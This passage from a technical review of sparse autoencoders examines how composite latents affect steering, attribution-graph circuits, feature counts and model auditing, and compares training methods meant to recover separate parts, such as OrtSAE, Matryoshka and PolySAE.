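*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores the two roles separately, using the words that a latent's direction most directly promotes. The input score measures how well those words match the text that activates the latent, and the output score measures how well they match the change in the model's output. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while latents with high input scores were relatively ineffective even when they looked relevant.

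The effect of steering a latent can match what the latent responds to. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) describes edits to a driving model's camera images that turned a green light red or added a stop sign or a pedestrian. Latents that became more active after these edits also tended to make the model brake when the researchers increased them directly. But a composite latent could also pass this test. Increasing a latent for "red light at a junction" should increase braking whether or not it also changes how the model represents the junction.

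### What to check before steering

A first check needs only the decoder. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Before You Steer* that if two directions have a cosine of $c$, adding $\alpha$ along one also moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the other. In the composite dictionary, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.5 with each of the two other blue latents and the two other square latents. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 18 such latents, and adding $\alpha$ along "blue square" would move the activation by $\alpha/2$ along each of them.

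Latents with close neighbours may even seem better for steering. Khan and colleagues measured how strongly they had to steer with a latent to raise a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents in crowded neighbourhoods generally needed less steering. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in Gemma 2 2B and −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B at the same layer number. They suggest that steering with such a latent also moves its neighbours, which helps if the neighbours promote the same behaviour. They didn't measure the effect on other behaviours, where the harm from steering with a composite latent would appear.

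Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured how far steering spread to other latents, using 300 latents in each of four models. Statistics computed before steering predicted part of the spread. The best predictor was crowding in GPT-2 Small and the latent's direct effect on next-word scores in Pythia 70M. The predictions were weaker in Gemma 2 2B. Close neighbours are therefore a reason to test a latent more carefully, but they don't prove that it will steer badly.

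The most direct test for a composite is to steer on inputs that share only one of its suspected parts. For "blue square", one would add the direction to red circles and ask about colour and shape separately. If both answers change, the latent doesn't control colour alone. For a monitor, one should measure recall separately on each combination, including rare ones, since high average recall can hide a missing latent.

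A latent's effect can change with steering strength, so testing a single strength isn't enough. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) examines a latent in Qwen3 1.7B that fires when the model disclaims having feelings or experiences as an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of relevant answers contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of 500, the model instead adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At 1,000, the disclaimers disappeared. The label from the latent's top examples described its behaviour only near the model's normal operating range.

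One should also ablate related latents together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three latents that they could suppress one at a time without affecting the model's answers to practical questions. When they suppressed all three, 7 of 72 answers contained placeholder text instead of real content. Random directions that distorted the activations by a similar amount produced placeholder text in only 6 of 2,400 answers. A harmless single ablation doesn't show that a property is unimportant, because other latents may compensate. Such compensation could easily happen in a dictionary that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square".

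Output quality needs a separate check, because a model that has largely stopped making sense may also stop mentioning blue, which would make the ablation look successful. In some of Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's tests, the usual detectors for loops and very short answers found no problems even though word variety had fallen to a third of normal.

If labelled examples are available, the latent is worth comparing with a direction computed from them, such as the average activation for blue objects minus the average for red ones. If both groups contain the same mix of shapes, shape cancels out in the subtraction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a comparison in which this difference-in-means method scored 0.239 for steering, SAE latents scored 0.165, and a method that trains a small adjustment to the activations scored 0.543. The difference in means beat the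 latents on only about 59% of individual concepts, so a latent is sometimes the better choice.

Giving up sparsity would probably make steering less precise. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) compares an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty to an otherwise identical one trained with an L2 penalty, which shrinks activations without making them sparse. When the two had a similar effect on the target, the L2 version caused up to 4.9 times as much unwanted change. So even if an L1 penalty encourages composites, it can still give cleaner control than a dense code.

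## How do composite latents change circuit diagrams and feature counts?

A circuit diagram shows the steps a network takes from input to output, with latents as the parts. When some latents are composite, the diagram can match the network's output but misrepresent the steps that produced it.

In an attribution graph, the kind introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, each node is a latent that is active at one position in one input. Other nodes stand for the input's tokens, the likeliest outputs, and whatever the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The edge from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ has the weight

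$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly its decoder direction drives the encoder of $t$. To make these effects add up, the method freezes the network's attention patterns at the values they took on that input. A raw graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune the nodes that hardly influence the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and gives up about 20% of the explained behaviour.

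Sparse feature circuits, an earlier method by Samuel Marks and colleagues, use gradients to estimate how much each SAE latent affects performance on a task, then keep the latents above a threshold. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the circuits the researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they recovered only about a fifth of the model's performance.

### One rule, three edges

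Suppose a later unit reads only "blue", with weight $w$. In a factored dictionary, the unit has one incoming connection, of weight $w$, from the "blue" latent. In the composite dictionary of nine coloured shapes, the "blue square" direction is $(a_{\text{blue}} + a_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, so its connection to the unit has weight $w/\sqrt{2}$. "Blue circle" and "blue triangle" connect to it with the same weight, and the other six latents have no connection to it.

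A graph for a single object shows only one of the three edges. A blue square activates its composite latent at $\sqrt{2}$, so that edge contributes $\sqrt{2} \times w/\sqrt{2} = w$, the same as an edge from a "blue" latent would. Because the "blue square" latent accounts for all of the unit's activity, a reader would naturally conclude that the unit responds specifically to blue squares. The reader would need graphs for other blue objects to correct this mistake.

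Averaging over inputs has a different problem. *Circuit Tracing* defines a connection strength that holds across inputs:

$$V_{s \to t} = w_{s \to t}\, \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

If the nine objects are equally common, this gives $w$ for the factored "blue" latent but only $w/3$ for each blue composite, since each shape makes up a third of the blue objects. With ten equally common shapes, each composite would get $w/10$. The total is still $w$, but a list of the unit's strongest connections could leave out all ten.

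Composites also make it harder to predict what an intervention will do. If we change blue to red in an earlier layer, a factored "square" latent stays on, but a composite "blue square" latent turns off and "red square", which wasn't in the original graph, turns on. This is one reason to recompute which latents are active after an intervention. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) reports that graphs between TopK SAEs predict post-intervention latent activations far better with this recomputation. Whether it also leads to more faithful circuits is still an open question.

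### A step that seems already done

Composite latents can also make a circuit diagram show a computation in the wrong layer. Suppose one layer represents "blue" and "square" separately, and a neuron in the next layer computes $\text{ReLU}(\text{blue} + \text{square} - 1)$. With a factored dictionary, the graph for a blue square has two edges of weight 1 into this neuron. Neither input alone can activate the neuron, so the graph correctly shows it combining two properties.

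With a composite dictionary, the neuron has a single incoming edge of weight 2, from "blue square". The dictionary's encoder detected this conjunction, using a threshold that the network doesn't have at that layer, but the diagram makes it look as if the earlier layer detected it and the neuron passes it on.

The weights of the inactive latents reveal the mistake. "Blue square" connects to the neuron with weight 1.41, while "blue circle" and "red square" each connect with weight 0.71. If the neuron responded to a conjunction that had its own direction, those last two weights would be zero. But a blue circle brings the neuron only up to its threshold, so the neuron doesn't activate or appear in that input's graph.

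It is unclear how often this happens in language models. A similar error, which doesn't involve composites, has been documented with the cross-layer transcoder. Its latents can write to all later layers, so they can do in one step what may take the network several. Given the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate dictionary for each layer had a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the cross-layer version collapsed into latents in layer 1. This makes graphs easier to read, with an average path length of 2.3 steps instead of 3.7. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen latents activating a Denmark latent, after which the two kinds reinforced each other, and the shorter graph left this out. If the network works as the longer graph shows, the shorter graph is wrong about the mechanism.

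Labels can cause the same confusion. The Anthropic researchers at first thought a latent for "6 plus 9" represented sums ending in 5, because of the text that followed it. That label would have placed the result of the addition one step too early.

### Grouping latents

Circuit researchers deal with overly specific latents mainly by grouping them into "supernodes". In one example from *Circuit Tracing*, a model has to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three latents respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's first letter matters for this task, so the researchers treated the three as one node. They chose each grouping by hand, according to what mattered on that prompt, and found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed.

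Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) point out in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotating one graph this way can take one to two hours. They had GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI language model, group latents by their descriptions. For 97 of 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", it found a group for the intermediate step (here, Texas). Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer. On arithmetic, however, where the difference between a digit and a pair of digits matters most, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure.

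Grouping the latents in one graph can't bring the three blue latents together, because a single object activates only one of them. That requires combining several inputs, and existing methods for doing so weren't designed for composites.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares units by which input tokens drive them and which outputs they promote, averaging over the prompts on which both units appear. Two units that never appear together get a similarity of zero. If each prompt had only one object, the latents "blue square" and "blue circle" would score zero even if they had identical effects. Arora and colleagues tested the method on neurons, which may suit it better because they tend to be active on more inputs. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups latents by their responses to a set of related prompts, and would have much the same problem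 if it relied on latents being active together.

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) presents another method, which groups latents by how far apart the network's activations are in the contexts where they fire. If features are perpendicular and have strength 1, a blue square is $\sqrt{2}$ away from both a blue circle and a red square, so distance gives no reason to group it by colour rather than by shape. The method uses activations from all layers, and a later layer that distinguishes only colours could break the tie. But the method would still assign the "blue square" latent to only one group, when it belongs with both the blue latents and the square latents.

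Pooling can also discard composites. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) combines graphs for several phrasings of the same fact. If a latent has score $\Phi(p)$ on phrasing $p$, its pooled score over $m$ phrasings is

$$\left(\frac{1}{m} \sum_p \Phi(p)^\rho\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With $\rho = 1/2$, the combined score favors latents that recur across phrasings. A latent that scores 1 on every phrasing gets a combined score of 1, while a latent that scores 1 on one of three phrasings and 0 on the others gets 1/9. Setting $\rho = 2$ favors strong effects on any single phrasing and gives the second latent 0.58. If a dictionary combined the fact with the style of the sentence, the choice of $\rho$ would largely determine whether the fact appeared in the result.

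For the coloured shapes, it would be better to vary the shape while keeping the colour fixed, then group latents by their effect on a single later unit. The "blue square" latent could then belong to the "blue" group for one unit and the "square" group for another.

Grouping doesn't help when the important step is in the attention patterns, which these graphs hold fixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, but the graph mostly showed that the model had copied the letter B, not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. Networks often use attention to match attributes with objects, so a graph may show which colour reached the answer without showing why.

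### Graphs from wider dictionaries

If wider dictionaries contain more composites, their latents should fire on fewer inputs. *Circuit Tracing* describes a test with twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during". A true "say 'during'" latent would fire on all twelve, but no latent did, and latents became less general as the dictionary grew. Ordinary feature splitting would have the same effect, so this doesn't show that the latents were composite.

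Wider dictionaries also made the graphs more complete, accounting for more of the computation and leaving less to the error nodes. But in the researchers' 18-layer test model, they made the graphs slightly less faithful, meaning worse at predicting how the network would respond to a disturbance.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how consistent circuits are across examples of the same task. For six tasks in Gemma 2 2B, they built a circuit of SAE latents for each example, then calculated what share of it consisted of latents found in at least half of the examples' circuits. The share ranged from 2% to 41% across tasks, compared with 91% to 100% for circuits made of attention heads and whole layers of neurons.

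Composites would lower this share. If a task always depends on "blue" and the three shapes are equally common, a factored "blue" latent appears in every circuit, while each composite appears in only a third of them. No composite then passes the 50% threshold, even though the network performs the same computation every time.

But a factored dictionary can also score low if the content changes between examples. In the indirect object task, where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, Li and Subramani removed the 256 latents that most examples shared, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Removing each example's most important latents made the correct name far less likely. They concluded that the shared latents represented the sentence template, while the latents that selected the name differed between examples. Even a factored dictionary should have different latents for different names.

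Li and Subramani also compared dictionaries with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents per layer on the three most consistent tasks. Consistency stayed the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition. This is mild evidence that wider dictionaries don't quickly replace parts with composites, although a fourfold increase is small and the narrower dictionary may already have contained many composites.

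Some latents do recur. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) examined graphs for concepts such as toxicity and sentiment over 100 prompts. The latents that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent, but a random latent is a weak baseline because most latents are rarely active. For toxicity and sentiment, the recurring latents were tied to specific words.

### Thirty parts or a thousand combinations

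Suppose objects vary in three attributes with ten values each. A factored dictionary needs 30 latents, a dictionary that combines only two of the attributes needs 110, and a dictionary of complete combinations needs 1,000. So we can't tell from a count of 1,000 latents whether the network has 30 concepts or 1,000.

Bricken and colleagues found so many latents for particular words in particular contexts that they suggested treating them as one family with two parameters, the word and the context. If every pair had its own latent, 200 words and 50 contexts would produce 10,000 latents from only 250 parts. Researchers also choose the number of latents before training, so the total mostly reflects their computing budget.

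### Is there a complete list?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. Composites make that doubtful, because a dictionary can use a latent for a common pair of features instead of a rare feature. There might be no width at which a dictionary is both complete and free of composites.

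The results of Leask and colleagues are consistent with this. Using stitching, they found that their narrower dictionaries lacked information, and using meta-SAEs, they found that many latents in their wider ones could be decomposed. They recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. They are unsure whether a canonical list of features exists, and their results don't rule out that a different training method would find one.

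Repeated training runs also produce different latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a result by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs, trained on Llama 3 8B from different random starts, shared only 30% of their latents. If both dictionaries were random samples from one fixed list of features, a 30% overlap would imply that the list is about 3.3 times as long as either dictionary. But the overlap could be equally low if no such list existed and each run divided the same activations differently.

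Stable latents are probably better candidates for a list of features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared 21 SAEs per layer of GPT-2 and found that stable latents were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in the next layer. But a stable latent can still be a composite, because the training objective rewards merging features that often occur together in every run.

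### Auditing a model by its latents

One proposed use of dictionaries is to audit a model by searching its latents for dangerous ones. The largest dictionary in *Circuit Tracing* has 30 million latents. At one minute each, reading them all would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 working years. Language models can label the latents much faster, but someone still has to interpret the list.

Composites make some problems easier to find but harder to remove. In the example with three attributes, suppose one of the 30 values is dangerous. An auditor who reads a random tenth of the factored dictionary has a 10% chance of finding it. In the composite dictionary, 100 of the 1,000 latents contain the dangerous value, so an auditor who reads a random tenth would almost certainly find it. But they would find only about ten of those 100 latents, and a monitor built from those ten would miss most cases.

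A factored dictionary has the opposite weakness. Latents for "password" and "send to an outside address" are unremarkable separately, but their combination is dangerous. A composite dictionary might have a latent for that combination, but an auditor using a factored one would have to consider pairs of latents. *Circuit Tracing* reports an average of 235 active latents per token for its largest dictionary, which makes about 27,000 pairs.

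Finding no dangerous latent is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. The dangerous property may also be missing from the dictionary. Even with 30 million latents, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, and the errors can be concentrated where an auditor most needs an explanation. When the Anthropic researchers gave the model a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, it refused. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had detected that the request was harmful.

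## Can training be changed so that dictionaries recover the parts?

Most attempts to prevent composite latents add a term to the SAE's loss or change how its latents activate. Researchers usually judge the results by how much the decoder directions overlap, since a "blue square" latent shares part of its direction with latents for other blue or square things. This measure is flawed, which weakens much of the published evidence.

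### The usual yardstick

For each latent, take the highest cosine similarity between its decoder direction and that of any other latent, then average over the $m$ latents:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Bussmann and colleagues use this average to measure composition, as do several later papers. For the nine coloured shapes, the composite dictionary correctly scores higher than the factored one. Each of its latents has a cosine of 0.5 with its nearest neighbours, so its average is 0.5, while the factored dictionary's is 0.

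But adding the six correct latents to the nine composites raises the average to 0.71, because "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue". The measure gets worse even though the dictionary now contains all the parts. Related features also raise the average, because even an ideal dictionary has to reproduce any similarity between the network's own directions.

A low score doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the parts. "Blue square", "red circle" and "green triangle" have no colour or shape in common, so a dictionary of these three composites scores 0. Random directions also have low scores. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 65,536 random directions would score about 0.09, lower than most trained dictionaries.

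### Pushing latents apart

Till proposed penalising overlap between decoder directions in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. This failed in the two-dimensional toy network because rotating all the directions together leaves the cosines between them unchanged. The same is true in any number of dimensions, so the penalty can't determine the dictionary's orientation without the reconstruction and sparsity terms.

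One version, in *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), adds up the squared inner products of all pairs of decoder directions. With 65,536 latents, there are about 2.1 billion pairs. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, use a cheaper penalty that considers only each latent's nearest neighbour:

$$\gamma \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \Big(\max_{j \in C(i),\, j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

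Here $C(i)$ is a random group of 8,192 latents that includes latent $i$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The groups change at every step, so any two latents share a group on about one step in eight.

Korznikov and colleagues trained BatchTopK SAEs with this penalty on Gemma 2 2B. The average nearest-neighbour cosine similarity was 2.7 times lower than without the penalty, close to the value for random directions. At an L0 of 70, absorption fell by 65%, and explained variance was only slightly lower. But composition, measured with Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE method, fell by only 15%. Absorption also makes decoder directions overlap, so much of the drop in cosine similarity may have come from reduced absorption, with many composites remaining.

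The penalty adds roughly $\gamma c^2/m to the loss for a composite latent with a cosine of $c$ to its nearest neighbour, however often the latent fires. But the more often the latent fires, the more it reduces the number of active latents or the reconstruction error. The penalty should therefore remove rare composites more easily than common ones. It also doesn't penalize a composite whose parts appear in no other latent, which is likely when two features seldom occur apart.

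### Penalising overlap in proportion to use

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also penalise similar directions, but take into account how active the latents are. Their loss adds

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j(i)} \rVert\big)$$

where $j(i)$ is the nearest neighbour of latent $i$, $\rho_i$ is the cosine between them (or zero if it is negative), and $Z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ on all inputs in a batch. The norm is the square root of the sum of squares, so it makes spreading a feature over several latents expensive. If "blue" has strength 1 on 100 inputs, a single latent for it has a norm of 10. Two latents that each cover half of those inputs have norms that add up to 14.1.

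Jin and colleagues designed the penalty for splitting and absorption, but the same arithmetic applies to composites. An example is a batch with one of each coloured shape, where every feature has strength 1.

| Dictionary | L1 summed over the batch | Norms summed over the latents |
|---|---|---|
| factored | 18 | 10.4 |
| composite | 12.7 | 12.7 |

The L1 penalty is lower for the composite dictionary, but the sum of norms is lower for the factored one, because the "blue" latent is reused on three objects. With two colours and two shapes, the sums would be equal. With ten of each, the composite dictionary's sum would be 2.2 times the factored one's.

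The weight $\rho_i^2$ limits the penalty to latents that overlap. When Jin and colleagues removed the weight, reconstruction got much worse and the average nearest-neighbour cosine rose from 0.10 to 0.43. They suggest that the penalty had become too strong and was merging latents that should have stayed separate. They acknowledge that even with the weight, the penalty may suppress distinct features whose directions are moderately similar.

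They also varied the strength of the penalty from 0.1 to 10. The average cosine fell steadily from 0.29 to 0.08, which is below the level for random directions. Reconstruction remained stable up to a strength of 5. Researchers can therefore get almost any score by adjusting the penalty, which is a problem if they also use the score as evidence that a dictionary has found the parts.

### Do lower cosines give cleaner edits?

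Jin and colleagues compared several methods on tests that intervene on the model. Spurious correlation removal measures how well ablating latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property. Targeted probe perturbation measures whether ablating latents for one class affects only that class. Higher scores are better on both. The table shows results for Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 100.

| Type of SAE | Average nearest-neighbour cosine | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
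|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.33 | 0.035 | 0.005 |
| Matryoshka | 0.19 | 0.117 | 0.037 |
| OrtSAE | 0.10 | 0.086 | 0.006 |
| C²R | 0.10 | 0.105 | 0.023 |

The Matryoshka SAE did best on both tests, although its cosine was almost twice that of the two SAEs trained to lower it. OrtSAE and C²R had nearly the same cosine, but C²R scored almost four times as high on targeted probe perturbation. The cosine is therefore a poor guide to how selectively latents can be used, at least outside the comparison with ordinary BatchTopK.

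A third test, RAVEL, is more relevant to composites. It checks whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. C²R performed about as well as ordinary BatchTopK, although its cosine was 70% lower. Korznikov and colleagues also report no clear gain from OrtSAE on this test. If these penalties had separated many attributes that the original latents combined, we would expect better scores. But edits that use several latents can partly make up for composites, so RAVEL might miss some of the benefit.

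### Making general latents work alone

Matryoshka SAEs don't penalise overlap at all. They put the latents in a fixed order and require several nested groups, each starting from the first latent, to reconstruct the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_n \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_n$ is the reconstruction from the first $n$ latents, and $M$ is the set of group sizes. The loss also includes a small auxiliary term to prevent dead latents, which never fire. Bussmann and colleagues either fix the group sizes in advance or draw them at random for each batch.

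Suppose the smallest group has six latents and learns the three colours and three shapes. A later "blue square" latent could replace "blue" and "square" whenever a blue square appears, so that one latent is active instead of two. But the six-latent reconstruction excludes the later latent, so it would miss the blue square entirely, for a squared error of 2. Because of this added error, the separate colour and shape latents have a good chance of surviving.

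The outcome changes if the smallest group has only three latents. Three colour latents miss the shape, which leaves a squared error of 1 on every object. The latents "blue square", "red circle" and "green triangle" reconstruct those three objects exactly. They reconstruct each of the other objects with an error of 1, using two latents at half strength. Their average error is 0.67, the lowest possible for any three latents without an offset. Adding an offset that supplies the average shape makes the colour latents as accurate as these composites, but no better. A small group can therefore learn composites, even ones that share no colour or shape.

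Real groups are much larger, but so is the number of features. In the comparison by Jin and colleagues, the smallest group had 2,048 of 65,536 latents. Chanin and colleagues call this version of the problem feature hedging.

Bussmann and colleagues tested Matryoshka training on known features arranged in a tree, with each feature present only if its parent was. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parents into their children, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered both with only slight overlap. This is good evidence that the method handles hierarchies, but the result may not extend to "blue" and "square", since neither is the other's parent.

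Korznikov and colleagues estimated that Matryoshka training takes about 50% more computation, and found that it explained about 2% less variance than OrtSAE. Martin-Linares and Ling add that the latents within a group can still be redundant or composite. They tried to find a more reliable core by training repeatedly and keeping only the latents with the greatest estimated effect on the language model's next-word loss. After seven rounds, 197 latents had persisted through the last two. This method is useful for selecting latents that the network is sensitive to, but a composite can still pass if both of its parts matter.

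### Trees of latents

*Tree SAE* builds the hierarchy into the encoder. It assigns each latent a parent, and the latent can fire only when its parent does. Training also requires each level of the tree, together with the levels above it, to reconstruct the activations. If "dog" is the parent of "corgi", "corgi" can't fire without "dog", so it can't absorb "dog".

A tree suits coloured shapes less well. "Blue square" belongs under both "blue" and "square", but each latent has only one parent. If that parent is "blue", nothing requires "square" to fire too. In tests on GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had a slightly higher average nearest-neighbour cosine than Matryoshka SAEs with the same number of latents, and more dead latents than the other SAEs tested. The higher cosine may be appropriate, because the paper argues that the parent and child directions should both point towards the child concept.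 If both have a cosine above 0.71 with that concept, they must have a positive cosine with each other.

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small SAE to each general latent. The representation of a corgi is the sum of "dog" and a vector for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs. With three colours and three shapes, however, this design could learn "square" three times, once under each colour, and use 12 latents instead of six. They also added a penalty meant to encourage composition. It reduced the number of dead latents, but they said they were unsure whether it encouraged composition because they didn't know how to measure compositionality.

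*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) changes the encoder to pick the latent that best matches the activation, subtract that latent's contribution, and repeat the process on what remains. This should help find a specific feature after removing a general one. But if a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", the encoder picks the composite, because its match with a blue square is 1.41, compared with 1 for each part. In the experiments in *Tree SAE*, this encoder gave the best reconstruction but had more absorption and more similar latents than TopK.

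### Penalising directions that decompose

Comparing latents in pairs can miss composites with many parts, since an equal mixture of six perpendicular parts has a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with each part. A meta-SAE can still reconstruct such a direction if it has the right meta-latents.

Levinson uses this as a training signal. A meta-SAE trains alongside the main SAE, and the main SAE pays a penalty for each decoder direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs easily:

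$$\lambda_2 \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat{d}_i \rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\hat{d}_i$ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of $d_i$, and $\sigma^2$ controls how quickly the penalty falls as the reconstruction error grows. Training alternates between ten steps for the main SAE and five for the meta-SAE. The main SAE's steps move its directions away from their reconstructions, and the meta-SAE's steps then fit the reconstructions to the new directions.

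On GPT-2 Large, the best setting lowered average co-occurrence between latents by 7.5% and increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. Composites can also lower average co-occurrence, as in the example of the nine coloured shapes, so the 7.5% drop is weak evidence that the dictionary recovered the parts. A stronger penalty increased co-occurrence. Levinson suggests that it was forcing apart directions whose similarity reflected real structure in the data.

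Interpretability scores improved by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. The score measures how well a language model, given a description of a latent, can tell a real example from one in which the most important words have been replaced; 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average gain is statistically clear but small, and only 51.6% of matched latents improved. On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the score by 8.6%, but those SAEs had not finished training.

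On Gemma, the ordinary SAE had one latent for "cookies", while the jointly trained SAE had one for baking and two for web browsers. It also separated Adobe Flash from sudden flashes. Like "too" and "let", these are disjunctions, so the examples don't show the method splitting conjunctions such as "blue square". The new latents weren't always easier to describe. The original "too" latent scored 0.727, while its replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

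### Letting latents interact

The methods so far keep the ordinary decoder, which adds up the contributions of the active latents. If the network has a real interaction term for blue squares, even accurate "blue" and "square" latents can't reproduce it. An ordinary dictionary needs another latent for either the interaction or the whole combination.

*PolySAE* keeps the ordinary encoder but adds products of activations to the decoder:

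$$\hat{x} = b + Az + \lambda_2\,B(z \otimes z) + \lambda_3\,\Gamma(z \otimes z \otimes z)$$

The list $z$ contains the latent activations, and $z \otimes z$ contains the product of every pair. The matrix $A$ holds the usual decoder directions, $B$ holds a direction for each pair, and $\Gamma$ holds one for each triple. The weights $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are learned. When both "blue" and "square" are active, the decoder can add a direction that neither latent contributes alone.

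Since 16,384 latents form about 134 million pairs, PolySAE doesn't store a separate direction for each. It gives each latent a short profile of about 64 numbers and learns 64 directions that all pairs share. If $u_{ir}$ is the $r$-th number in latent $i$'s profile and $c_r$ is the $r$-th shared direction, the direction for latents $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{r=1}^{64} u_{ir}\,u_{jr}\,c_r$$

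Triples work the same way, with three profile numbers multiplied together. On GPT-2 Small, this adds about 3% to the number of parameters. The saving depends on interactions sharing a simple structure, as they do in adding digits on a circle but not in a lookup table with an unrelated entry for every pair.

PolySAE reduces the need for composites, but the sparsity limit still favors them. With an interaction term, PolySAE can represent a blue square using two active latents, where an ordinary factored dictionary needs three. A composite dictionary still needs only one, and the limit counts active latents, not their products.

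The researchers tested PolySAE on four language models with TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training. Reconstruction error stayed similar. They also used the single most relevant latent to classify texts by properties such as language, topic and sentiment, and the average F1 score rose by about 8 percentage points. Learning separate latents for the parts should raise this score, because a "blue square" latent misses most blue objects, but reducing feature splitting would raise it in the same way. The gain was 11.7 points on GPT-2 Small and only 3.3 on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model tested.

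To check whether the interactions merely reflected which latents fire together, the researchers compared the strength of each pair's interaction with how often the pair co-occurred. The correlation was only 0.06, compared with 0.82 for the covariance of activations in an ordinary SAE. Covariance should track co-occurrence because it is calculated from joint activity. The low correlation for the interactions rules out the explanation that they merely reflect co-occurrence, but it doesn't show that they are meaningful, since random interaction weights would also have a correlation near zero.

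GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs of latents on whether their interaction matched the combined concept, and 12% scored above 0.9. In one example, latents for "star" and "coffee" interacted on "Starbucks". The other 88% are harder to interpret, and we don't know how many random pairs would score above 0.9.

The researchers also steered GPT-2 Small towards 27 combined concepts. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" produced text that named the Keystone pipeline. PolySAE directions made the target word more likely than ordinary SAE directions did for 21 of the 27 concepts. Each steering vector was the sum of two ordinary decoder directions, $d_i + d_j$, with no interaction term, so the test suggests that PolySAE learned better directions for the parts but doesn't test its directions for the pairs. The concepts also came from PolySAE's own examples, which may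 have favoured it.

### Pairs by design and parts from labels

*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach. Its method, KronSAE, builds latents as combinations. The encoder computes a set of base activations $p_i$ and a set of extension activations $q_j$, and each latent's activation is

$$f_{ij} = \sqrt{p_i\,q_j}$$

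after a ReLU has removed negative values. The latent fires only if both inputs are positive. With three colours as bases and three shapes as extensions, the encoder needs six units to produce nine composite latents. This saves encoder parameters while keeping reconstruction close to that of an ordinary SAE. It also leaves the parts visible in the encoder, if the bases and extensions really do learn colours and shapes. But a colour that occurs without a shape would activate none of the nine latents.

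Researchers can specify the parts if they know which ones they want. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues, 2026) assigns a block of ten numbers to each labelled concept, such as "blond hair" or "blue eyes". The block has the same learned values whenever the concept is present and is zero otherwise. Training learns only these values and a decoder that reconstructs the activations from them. A composite has no block of its own, so the model must represent it with the blocks of its parts.

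The researchers trained the method on about 1,500 prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, leaving out some combinations, such as blond hair with blue eyes. They then took a blue-eyed character with brown hair and swapped the hair block for a blond one. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair colour changed correctly in all of them. The edits sometimes changed other parts of the image too, and the researchers note that hair colour may be an easy case.

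Of these methods, this one tests the recombining of parts most directly. But the labels specify what the parts are, so the method avoids the hard problem of identifying them and can't find a feature that nobody labeled.

### How the methods compare

| Method | What it assumes | Main cost | Tested on known parts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrtSAE | separate features have little overlap | slightly worse reconstruction, 4.6% dead latents | no |
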